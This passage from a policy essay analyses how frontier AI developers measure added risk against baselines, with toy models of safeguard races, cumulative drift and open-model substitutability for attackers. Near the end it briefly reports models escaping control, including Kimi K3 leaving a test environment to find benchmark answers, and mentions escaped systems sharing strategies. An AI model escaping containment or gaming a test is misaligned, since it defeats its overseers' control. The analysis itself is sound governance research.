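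Their main worry is a shift toward post-AI baselines, under which each model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose three developers take turns releasing slightly better models, and each release adds 0.3 percentage points to the total risk. If each model is compared with those already on the market, every release stays under a 1% limit, even though the total reaches 3% after ten releases. If the baseline is the world before the first release, the fourth model fails, because the total risk has reached 1.2%.

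The growth is faster if the rule allows a proportional increase. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. If the total starts at 0.5% and each new model raises it by a tenth, it passes 1% at the eighth release and 5% at the twenty-fifth. The paper also calls it bad risk management to judge a developer's open-weight releases against its previous ones, although it says comparing a new model with others on the market has some value.

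Moving baselines remain in use. The open-weight framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 bases the amount of scrutiny a model receives on how it compares with the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the best closed models warrants the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that only equals them requires standardised tests and shared safety guidance. A developer whose model is ahead of the frontier could therefore avoid the audit by waiting for its rivals to catch up, without making the model any safer. Tse and colleagues do want developers to retest after any material change to a model's training, tools or manner of release, so that they don't rely on outdated results.

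Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify which baseline they use, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A company can easily do the first two by itself. The third is hard because, in the substitute case, no single developer can reduce the aggregate risk at all.

In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, draws a similar contrast between static standards from a past date and assessments of marginal risk. According to GovAI, the forum acknowledged that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that they might benefit from harmonising their practices. The concern is therefore not limited to outside critics.

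Anthropic's policy has a fixed baseline in a footnote. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a well-resourced team could use a model to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists. According to the footnote, "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

Without that footnote, once one company released a model that could replace the specialist, a team would no longer need to recruit one, and every later model would fall below the threshold. The footnote ensures that the tenth such model counts the same as the first. A frozen baseline also prevents companies from using one another's conduct as their reference point.

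### The same charge in symbols

Let F be the set of models that existed on the date of the baseline. The fixed-baseline charge for developer i is then:

charge of i = v(F with i) − v(F)

If the models in F were harmless, this charge would equal the gross charge and overcount in the same way. If the older models already posed a 0.5% risk, each developer's charge in the substitute case would be 2.5%, and nobody would be charged for the 0.5%. The regulator would have to deduct that 0.5% from the budget before dividing up the rest, or developers who were in the market early would get it as a free allowance.

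Applying the same subtraction to the whole industry at once gives the total risk that AI has added, which is the figure a budget needs. Researchers have begun to estimate this for particular threats. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement to quantify each step of an attack without language models, then estimates how the numbers change when attackers have access to the models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar method to cyberattacks such as phishing and the extortion of small businesses with ransomware. Its estimate of the risk with AI assumes that all the attackers in a scenario make full use of the technology, so the added risk is attributed to AI as a whole rather than to any one company.

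For loss of control, the general methodology has no baseline to subtract, because a world without AI has no AI system that could escape. The absolute risk and the added risk are therefore the same.

### How a fixed baseline ages

Ziosi and colleagues observe that most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against predefined criteria within a stable baseline. A stable baseline is easier to maintain in an industry that changes slowly than in AI, where a 2023 baseline gets harder to reconstruct every year. An experimenter who wants a control group without modern AI now has to keep participants from seeing AI-written search results and from relying on habits they learned from using chatbots. The historical frequencies in the risk models have a similar problem. Cyberattack data from before AI describe targets and criminal gangs that have since changed, while recent data already include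 attacks that AI made easier.

The world of 2023 also lacked the defences that people have built since. If AI has helped to find and repair software flaws, a new model's attacks might succeed less often today than they would have in 2023. In that case, a charge based on the 2023 world would overstate the danger.

A frozen baseline isn't always the stricter choice, either. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly historical. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI capabilities improve, or are expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate the company observed before AI contributed significantly to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. In July 2026, Anthropic considered a case where progress stayed at its old pace but would have been dramatically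 slower without AI tools. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. AI could therefore account for half of the progress, and a comparison with the past would show no change.

Updating the baseline would deal with some of these problems but bring back the old one, because moving the date from 2023 to 2026 would remove from developers' charges all the risk they had added in between. A regulator could instead update the defences and the data while still leaving out rival models. This seems the most sensible compromise, but the baseline would then describe a world that never existed, whereas everyone can agree on what the best models of 2023 were.

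### Comparisons that an outside authority sets

Companies wrote the baselines above for themselves. Under the European transport principle GAMAB, an outside authority sets the comparison, and a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Alaga and Chen's post-AI baseline also refers to what is already in use, but it includes the most risk-enabling models available, whereas GAMAB takes the current standard of good practice as the minimum. A railway company that applied the post-AI baseline could build a train as dangerous as the worst one on the network.

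GAMAB requires each new system to be no worse than the last, but does not limit the number of systems. In the independent case, a fourth developer with the same 1% risk would satisfy it but raise the total risk from 2.97% to 3.94%.

GAMAB also depends on knowing how safe the existing system is. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) study the closest equivalent in AI, a system that replaces an organisation's existing process. They point out that nobody may know the true error rate even of the old process, because outcomes come too late, cost too much to check or were never recorded. This is especially common for long-standing systems that people regard as safe by convention. There is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes comparable to railway accident statistics.

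The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines an absolute test with a limited comparison. In *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the Future of Life Institute describes a measure under which signatories set a clear, measurable threshold of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify and explain how these thresholds guide their decisions. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody adds the risks together.

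According to GovAI, the code's sixth commitment, on security, appears to let a company assess its risk from theft relative to open models, much as Google DeepMind's provision on theft does. GovAI finds it less clear whether the code allows a similar comparison for safety measures, such as those that stop a model from helping with an attack.

The comparison with open models is probably the easiest to defend of all the comparisons with other models. A regulator can download an open model and test it instead of relying on one company's guess about another's secrets. The developer of an open model also can't recall it, so its danger is unavoidable in a way that the danger from a rival's closed model is not. But the exemption grows as open models improve, and the most permissive publisher in the world ends up deciding how well everyone else must guard their models.

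### A hybrid charge

A regulator that wanted a single number with some of the merits of both charges could use the larger of two amounts:

hybrid charge of i = the larger of v(N) − v(N without i) and k × v({i})

The first amount is the counterfactual charge, and the second is a fraction k of the gross charge, where the regulator chooses k between 0 and 1. The second amount sets a minimum charge for a developer, however many rivals could take its place. To make the minimum easier to measure, the regulator could use the fixed-baseline charge in place of v({i}).

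With k at one third, each developer in the substitute case pays a third of its gross charge, or 1%, and the three charges sum to exactly 3%. The other cases work out less neatly:

| Case | Total risk | Hybrid charge, each | Hybrid charges, sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Independent | 2.97% | 0.98% | 2.94% |
| Joint | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Any two of the three developers are enough | 3% | 0% | 0% |

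The last row is the asbestos problem again. Both amounts are zero, so taking the larger of them doesn't help.

The exact match in the substitute case is also partly luck, because k happens to equal one divided by the number of developers. With ten interchangeable developers and the same k, the charges would sum to 10%. If a regulator lowered k to 1/10 to correct this, it would bring back the problem of shares that shrink as the number of companies grows.

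The hybrid does let a regulator guarantee a limit on total risk. When developers are substitutes to any degree, their gross charges sum to at least the total risk. Each hybrid charge is at least a third of the gross charge, so the hybrid charges sum to at least a third of the total risk. A regulator that kept their sum below a third of 1% could therefore be certain that the total was below 1%, without knowing how far one model could replace another. The drawback is that if the risks were independent, the industry could use only about a third of its budget.

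The hybrid also penalises a developer whose presence makes everyone safer. In the race between three developers, the careful one lowered the total risk by about 10 percentage points, although it would have posed a 40% risk alone. Its hybrid charge is a third of 40%, or about 13 points. A regulator could exempt any developer with a negative counterfactual charge, but then every company would have reason to claim that it was the careful one. To set k, the regulator has to judge how much of that claim to believe, and how much a company should still be charged when others would have done the same.

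## What happens when every developer's baseline is its rivals' conduct

When a company says its rivals would have done the same, those rivals may be saying the same about it. Suppose two developers, A and B, plan to release interchangeable models, either of which is enough to create the full 3% risk. The risk is 3% if A releases its model and still 3% if it doesn't, because B will release its own. A concludes that its release adds no risk, and B concludes the same about its own.

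| Total risk | B releases | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A releases | 3% | 3% |
| A holds back | 3% | 0% |

Each claim is true as long as the other company's plan stays fixed. But A treats B's release as given because B plans to go ahead, and B plans to go ahead because it treats A's release as given. If both held back, the risk would be gone. This is a circular baseline, in which each developer measures its added risk against the conduct of others, who measure their added risk against that developer's conduct. The same thing happens if A uses B's conduct as its baseline, B uses C's, and C uses A's.

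Under counterfactual charging, the companies comply if both release, which is the dangerous outcome, but they also comply if neither does. If both are holding back, a release by A would add 3 percentage points of risk, three times the 1% budget, so A would fail the test and doesn't release. The same test keeps B from releasing. Which outcome occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

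If the baseline includes only models that already exist, whoever goes first faces the full 3% charge, so the safe outcome lasts until somebody breaks the rule. If it also includes models that rivals are expected to release, both companies can go ahead at once, and each company's forecast helps make the other's come true. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has developed or released a dangerous model, while Anthropic's 2024 footnote also covered a rival about to pass a threshold.

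Offers to pause can be circular too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly review of companies' safety practices, describes several from the first half of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All the offers depended on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on the same verifiable terms. No company committed to going first, and no one defined what would trigger or end a pause or who would decide.

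These conditions are fairly reasonable, because only a joint stop would lower the risk. But if every company promises to stop only when the others do, they can all keep their promises without anyone stopping.

### A small model of falling standards

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Each of three developers blocks a share s of the attacks that people attempt with its model, and the full standard is 0.9. Attackers use whichever model blocks the least. If the risk without any safeguards is 3%, then:

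total risk = 3% × (1 − lowest s)

At the full standard, the total is 0.3%, comfortably within a 1% budget. Safeguards cost money, so assume that each developer does only what its rule requires. Under the first rule, a developer may drop to the level of its weakest rival:

required s = the smaller of 0.9 and the lowest s among the developer's rivals

If all three developers are at the same level, the rule keeps them there. At 0.9, none of them may drop, but at 0.6 or any other common level below 0.9, none of them has to improve.

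Suppose one developer's filters break and its level falls to 0.6. Attackers switch to its model, and the total risk rises to 1.2%. The other two may now drop to 0.6 as well. When they do, the total stays at 1.2%, so both can truthfully report that weakening their safeguards added no risk.

The damage appears when the first developer repairs its filters and returns to 0.9. If the others had stayed at 0.9, the total would go back to 0.3%. But they are both at 0.6, and each is allowed to stay there as long as the other does. The total remains at 1.2%, and the first developer is now allowed to drop to 0.6 too. To restore the standard, at least two developers would have to raise their safeguards voluntarily and keep them there until the third has to follow.

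GovAI calls this kind of decline a "race to the bottom". The least responsible company sets the baseline for the industry, and a single defector can make it fall quickly as others try to avoid a competitive disadvantage. GovAI thinks this could happen in the AI market unless a government or regulator can intervene.

OpenAI's proviso that its safeguards must stay "more protective" than the other developer's gives a different result. Suppose each developer must stay 0.1 above its weakest rival, up to the full standard of 0.9. If all three are at 0.6, each must move up to 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.9. When everyone follows this rule, 0.9 is the only stable level, and the industry recovers from an accident within a few rounds of review.

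An outsider that follows no rule can still lead the others to lower their levels. If a fourth developer stays at 0.4, the other three may settle at 0.5. The total risk is then 1.8%, the same as if the three had stayed at 0.9, because attackers use the outsider's model. The proviso makes a difference only if the outsider leaves or improves. The three then return to 0.9 in four rounds, whereas under the first rule they would have dropped to 0.4 and stayed there.

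The outcome depends on the size of the margin, which OpenAI's policy doesn't specify. With a margin of 0.01, the three developers would settle at 0.41 and need 49 rounds to recover. The outcome also depends on how many developers have a margin. If one must stay 0.1 above its weakest rival but the other two only have to match theirs, those two can stay at 0.6 indefinitely, with the first at 0.7. If two of the three have the margin, all three recover. Of the clauses that GovAI quotes, only OpenAI's includes a margin.

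Standards can also fall because developers misjudge safeguards, even without an outsider or an accident. GovAI warns that companies may overrate their own safeguards or underrate their competitors', and that competitive pressure could make these biases worse. If every developer thinks its rivals' safeguards are 0.05 weaker than they are, the matching rule lowers the common level by 0.05 each round, from 0.9 to 0.4 in ten rounds. A margin of 0.1 is enough to offset that error, but an error larger than 0.1 would start the decline again.

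The model pessimistically assumes that companies weaken their safeguards whenever they are allowed to. GovAI points out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and can protect a company after an incident. A safer company may also be better prepared for future regulation and have more influence over it. Companies that value these advantages might keep strong safeguards even when a rival's conduct would excuse weaker ones.

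### Drift without weaker safeguards

Under a moving baseline, risk can also build up while every developer keeps its safeguards unchanged. If developers accept releases that each add 0.2 percentage points of risk, the sixth takes the total over the 1% budget and the fifteenth brings it to 3%. At one release a month, the industry would exceed its budget within half a year.

Requiring each developer to count its own earlier releases would not solve this. If three developers take turns releasing models, then by the time the total risk reaches 3%, each has released five models and added exactly 1 percentage point. Every developer is within a 1% limit, but together they have used three times the budget.

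GovAI describes a similar "boiling frog" dynamic in safeguards, in which several companies each make small cuts that seem justified in isolation and nobody notices the combined effect. GovAI finds this plausible too, especially if no regulator or other body monitors the total risk. OpenAI's clause could permit such cuts because it rules out only a "meaningful" increase in overall risk. GovAI points out that a company would first have to establish how large an increase is meaningful.

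A rule that prevents a race to the bottom may not stop drift, because a new model can have better safeguards than every rival and still add 0.2 points of risk. To detect drift, somebody has to keep a running total of risk for the whole industry.

### Whether standards have fallen

Researchers at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025). Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment anyone had made on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies promise far less than their peers have shown to be possible. Because the scores describe one period, they don't show whether standards have fallen.

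The researchers could compare successive versions of only two frameworks, those of xAI and Google DeepMind, and both had become weaker or vaguer in places. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in many of its other commitments. Google DeepMind used to promise that it would update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough), but since September 2025 it has said only that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. It also replaced the names of three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

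The researchers list seven changes for the two companies, and only one concerns rivals. They found that Google DeepMind's new version lets the company justify a deployment by comparing the added risk with that of its competitors, which the previous version did not. GovAI reports that the same revision also made the company less dependent on other developers in one respect, by removing a statement that its adoption of the protocols might depend on what others did. The two accounts are compatible because the old statement was about adopting the protocols at all, while the new provision is about releasing particular models.

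For the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds, and that some had made their commitments depend on what competitors did. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute argues that such conditional commitments encourage a race to the bottom.

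Some accounts overstate these changes. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes the leading companies as having "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols, but Anthropic published a long explanation of its changes. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index, says that Anthropic will now consider a pause only if its competitors do the same. This omits the company's commitment to delay when it has a clear lead.

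The index also comes from one side of the debate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent members of the panel share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, wrote the essay against marginal risk, and another, Robert Trager, also works at GovAI. The panel's criticism of competitor clauses is therefore not fully independent of the earlier criticism by Krueger and GovAI.

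The companies' overall grades are more mixed than the headline about broken pledges suggests. Since the winter 2025 edition, four companies' grades have fallen, Meta's has risen and three have stayed the same. The comparison is rough because the new edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which have little to do with the strength of a safety framework.

Both reviews rely mainly on what companies have published, so neither can show whether real safeguards now block fewer attacks. The SaferAI researchers point out that a company could strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public promises. It might also have learned that an earlier commitment was badly calibrated. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders often can't tell whether either of these happened.

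The law may be another cause. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. A company that faces a fine for breaking a promise has a reason to write "may" instead of "will", whatever its rivals do. Commercial pressure can have the same effect, because a company in a hurry to release a model might want weaker requirements even if its policy never mentioned a competitor's safeguards.

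The evidence for a circular baseline would be stronger if a company had weakened its safeguards and cited a rival's earlier weakening as the reason. It would be stronger still if similar companies without competitor clauses had kept their standards. The available evidence falls well short of this, since no company appears to have publicly invoked such a clause. GovAI found six companies that compare themselves with competitors, and all six introduced the relevant wording between October 2024 and April 2025. These dates might suggest copying, but they don't show that all six weakened their standards, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in that period and had no earlier, stricter versions to weaken.

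Several leading companies have weakened their written commitments. Anthropic is the clearest case of rivals contributing to this, since it gave their conduct as a reason for dropping its unconditional commitment. Nobody has shown that real safeguards are declining as they do in the model.

### Ways to break the circle

A regulator could freeze the baseline at a date before any of the rival models existed, such as 2023. A and B would then each have a charge of 3%, because neither company's plans could change the baseline. The regulator would need an agreed date and good evidence of what attackers could do then. Companies would have an incentive to argue for a later date or to exaggerate what older tools could do. If they persuaded the regulator that the technology of 2023 already posed a 2.5% risk, each charge would fall to 0.5%. Sellers of carbon offsets have a similar incentive to inflate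 their baselines.

The SaferAI researchers cite an objection from the Frontier Model Forum that static thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a fair concern about acting alone, but it doesn't make the measurement wrong, and it has less force if the same frozen baseline applies to every competitor.

Another option is to keep rivals in the baseline but assume that they stay within the budget. In the three-developer model, the regulator would assume that the other two block 0.9 of attacks, whatever they actually do. A developer that dropped to 0.6 would raise the total in this scenario from 0.3% to 1.2%, and the presence of a real competitor at 0.6 would not reduce its charge. Someone would have to specify how much risk a rival within the budget would still pose. Developers with interchangeable models would argue for a high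 figure, because the risk assumed to come from rivals reduces their own charges.

Assuming good conduct also hides danger in the joint case, where the 3% risk arises only if all three developers take part. If each developer assumes that the other two are safe, each concludes that its own model adds no risk, so all three pass and the 3% risk remains.

A regulator could avoid this problem by removing the whole group from the baseline. For A and B together, the added risk is 3% minus zero. This calculation also gives the right total in the joint case, but the regulator still has to divide that total among the companies or require them to act together. The regulator also needs a list of members. A company could try to stay off the list by arguing that its model is less capable than the others or that another firm is the real developer.

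The problem is more serious when an equally dangerous model is beyond the regulator's reach. Removing every company on the list would then leave the risk at 3%, so the group's added risk would be zero. The same circle would reappear between countries, because American companies as a group could point to Chinese ones, and Chinese companies could point back. This helps to explain why the companies offered to pause only if both countries took part.

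The table compares these baselines. The outsider is a developer that the regulator can't control and whose model alone is enough to create the 3% risk. The third row assumes that the outsider is also safe, which may be far from true.

| Baseline | Substitute case | Substitute case with an outsider | Joint case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals as they are | 0% each | 0% each | 3% each |
| Frozen before any of the models existed | 3% each | 3% each | 0% each |
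| Rivals assumed to be safe | 3% each | 3% each | 0% each |
| Whole group removed, except any outsider | 3% together | 0% together | 3% together |

A regulator could measure each developer's risk against a frozen baseline and check the total by estimating how much risk would disappear if the whole group were removed. The frozen baseline prevents developers from excusing themselves by pointing to one another, and the group calculation catches dangers that arise only from a combination of models. Neither calculation gives the regulator control over developers outside the group.

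Companies are unlikely to settle on such an arrangement on their own, which is the main argument for having an outside body set one baseline for everyone. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation the regulator, not each company, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable. AI developers apply their thresholds inconsistently. Some treat a dangerous capability as a reason to stop development or withhold a model, others as a reason to tighten safeguards. A common baseline would at least make their decisions comparable.

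CNN reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment (cited in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The talks followed a July essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under government oversight.

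An industry body could reproduce the original problem if it based its standard on what its members already did, because the companies' own conduct would still set the baseline. It would need the authority to set a standard that some members did not meet, and enough access to check whether they met it. The companies' present commitments on access are not encouraging. The SaferAI researchers found that none of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The Future of Life Institute also questions the independence of existing tests, partly because Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay outside testers.

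Individual companies can act before such a body exists. According to Krishan, the index's panel wants companies to remove the conditions from their promises to pause and to push for comprehensive safety legislation. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, sympathizes with people in the companies who feel trapped in the race, and thinks only binding standards for everyone can work in the end.

The three-developer model partly supports both views. A single developer that always stays at 0.9 can't restore the standard, because the other two can still match each other at 0.6. But if two developers stay at 0.9, the third has no weak rival to match and must return to 0.9. This works only without an outsider. If there were one at 0.4, the third developer could drop to 0.4 despite the other two's promises.

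## Whether one developer's model can stand in for another's in causing harm

A company that excuses its own release by pointing to a rival's assumes that the rival's model could do the same harm. If it could, a counterfactual charge near zero is correct. Whether it could depends on how the harm comes about, so misuse, accidents and loss of control need separate answers. Someone planning an attack can look for whichever model helps most. But a person who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot wasn't looking for the least safe one, and no one chooses which system escapes its developer's control.

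### What an attacker needs in order to switch

GovAI considers a terrorist who wants a model's help with a biological weapon. Two companies have equally capable models, but one has weak safeguards. The other company can weaken its own safeguards without adding risk only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. GovAI did not measure these conditions, but judged the first two "questionable" and the third "unlikely".

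An attacker may choose a famous model because they don't know that an obscure one would help more. If the famous model's developer then weakens its safeguards, that attacker is more likely to succeed, even though the obscure model was already available. This probably applies more to novices than to professional criminals, who can read published test results.

GovAI thinks switching between models is probably cheap in most cases, but that some models need more computing power or are harder to build into other software, and that moving from a closed model to an open one can be costly. Other evidence mostly suggests that switching is easy. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface, and found that popular apps routinely used several. Price is not much of an obstacle either. *How Far Behind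 the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same amount of text cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

People who want to run and modify the largest open models themselves still need a lot of computing power and expertise, according to Tse and colleagues. But once a skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, people with fewer resources can download it.

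Models can also be more dangerous together than any of them is alone, so another model can add risk even when attackers already have a capable one.

A developer's counterfactual charge can be large even if most attackers know of an equivalent model and most of those can switch to it. Suppose that every attacker starts with one developer's model, and that together they create a 3% risk. The developer withdraws the model. Attackers who account for 80% of the risk know of an equivalent, and 80% of that group, again measured by risk, can switch to it. The remaining risk is 64% of 3%, or 1.92%, so the developer's counterfactual charge is 1.08%, slightly more than the whole 1% budget.

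### How far behind the open models are

Most of the evidence on substitutes compares open-weight models with the best closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind this estimate in *The Epoch Brief*, but warn that some come from only a few tests. The best open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had since reached 171.

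On general benchmarks the gap looks smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach the score of the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. As of 3 December, that closed model had been out for 93 days. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model followed.

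The general lag may be longer than three months, though. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private benchmarks. If that applies here, the lag is closer to six months.

A lag measured at one moment can also go out of date quickly. In June 2026, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier, and that it was therefore too late to keep powerful hacking abilities away from attackers. A month later, a joint British and American assessment scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32.2% on hacking, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study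 shows*). But by December, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks (AISI, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*). Uren's claim was several months premature, and a counterfactual charge has to count those months.

### Similar scores and unequal danger

An attack often takes several skills, and two models can match on one and differ on another. GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Mythos 5 at finding software flaws (84.5% to 83.8%), according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But it scored 54.4% at turning flaws into working attacks, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. A company that compared the models only on finding flaws would wrongly conclude that they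 were interchangeable.

Small differences in the success rate per step also grow over a long attack. One of AISI's simulated networks requires 32 steps. If a model succeeds at each step 98% of the time and can't retry, it completes all 32 about 52% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes them about 19% of the time. AISI's July results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the closed frontier on short tasks but nearly seven months behind on long attacks. AISI treats the long-attack comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

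A model with a lower score can also be capable enough to cause serious harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The attacks covered six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each. A stronger closed model might add little for an attacker who needs only attacks like these.

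The attacker also needs a model that won't refuse the task. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the offensive cyber or potentially dangerous biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A closed developer can also monitor its users and ban them, which an open developer can't. An attacker can therefore replace a closed model with an open one more easily than the reverse. The argument that the attacker could have used another model is much weaker when an open developer points to a well-guarded closed model than when a closed developer points to an open one.

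*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, more than the 85.7% solved by DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash. The released model solved 81%, less than V4.1-Flash.

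That comparison, by which the release appears to add nothing, doesn't show whether the two models fail at the same tasks. For an attacker who has both, Kimi K3.1 Pro could add anything from nothing, if it solves only tasks that V4.1-Flash also solves, to 14.3 percentage points, if it solves every task on which V4.1-Flash fails. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also far better at these tasks than Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%, and a regulator with a fixed baseline would charge Moonshot for the improvement.

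Tse and colleagues say that removing training data is one of the more durable safeguards for an open model, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. The safeguard is incomplete because a user can still supply the missing information while using the model.

### Harm that arrives early

Even if a rival would later have released a perfect substitute, the developer that releases first adds risk for the period before the substitute would have arrived. Suppose a developer releases a model in January that creates a 3% yearly risk, and a rival would have released an equivalent model in July anyway. The risk would exist from July onwards with or without the first developer, so the early release adds only the risk from January to July. This is a one-time addition of about 1.5 percentage points, half of the yearly 3%.

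With a lag of six months, the developer would add more risk than the whole budget for a year. With a lag of three months, it would add 0.75 points and stay within the budget. The break-even lag is four months, which is within the range of published estimates, so the available measurements can't settle whether such a release would be acceptable.

Each advance adds to the risk once, so a developer that is first with a new danger of this size every year adds 1.5 points every year, even though a rival always catches up. The lag may also understate what the leader adds, because if rivals learn from its published methods or train on its models' outputs, they would have taken longer without the leader. The counterfactual charge leaves this out because it holds rivals' conduct fixed.

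A lag can also reduce risk. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. If repairs made between January and July cut the yearly risk from the rival's model from 3% to 2%, the first developer would have lowered later risk by one percentage point a year. This would be a net benefit from the start only if the first developer's own safeguards held during those six months, because otherwise attackers would get the same head start.

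### Accidents grow with the number of users

Accidents are different because ordinary users don't seek out the least safe model. GovAI's examples include harmful health advice, assistance with suicide attempts and the mental health effects sometimes called "AI psychosis". Suppose two chatbots have 100 million users each, and a flaw in one seriously harms one user in a million every year, or 100 people. If the other company drops its safeguards and its chatbot develops the same flaw, the total rises to 200 people a year. The first company's carelessness doesn't reduce the second company's charge, because the second company's users weren't exposed to the flaw before.

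The US Food and Drug Administration already counts exposure when it assesses the risk of medical devices. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes how the agency considers the likelihood that a device malfunctions, the likelihood that the malfunction harms a patient, and the number of patients exposed.

The answer is less clear when a company leaves the market. If both chatbots have the flaw and all the departing company's users move to the other one, the flaw still harms 200 people. If half of them stop using chatbots instead, it harms 150. Fradkin's data suggest that not all users move between rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its own older model fell, but use of competing models did not obviously change. Two Google models also gained users without an obvious loss elsewhere. However, the data are from early 2025, leave out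 ChatGPT's own app, and cover model releases rather than withdrawals.

The shared budget also counts catastrophes, and 100 separate injuries would not usually qualify as one. Accidents matter to the budget mainly when a model is part of a system such as a hospital network or a power grid, where one failure could harm many people. More such deployments create more chances of failure, but Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a few open models, the same flaw can make them fail together. A single catastrophe might then involve several developers, and their chances of causing one would overlap.

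### Separate systems, separate chances

An AI system is no less likely to escape human control because a rival has built an equally dangerous one. GovAI says that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, a second could double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the combined probability is 1.99%.

Models from more than one company have already made minor escapes. OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, and Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. Neither escape was a catastrophe, but one plainly did not substitute for the other.

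The chances that different developers' systems cause a catastrophe could depend on each other. A flaw in shared technology would make several systems fail together, so each developer would add less to the total risk than its system would pose alone. But GovAI warns that escaped systems might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, in which case each developer would add more.

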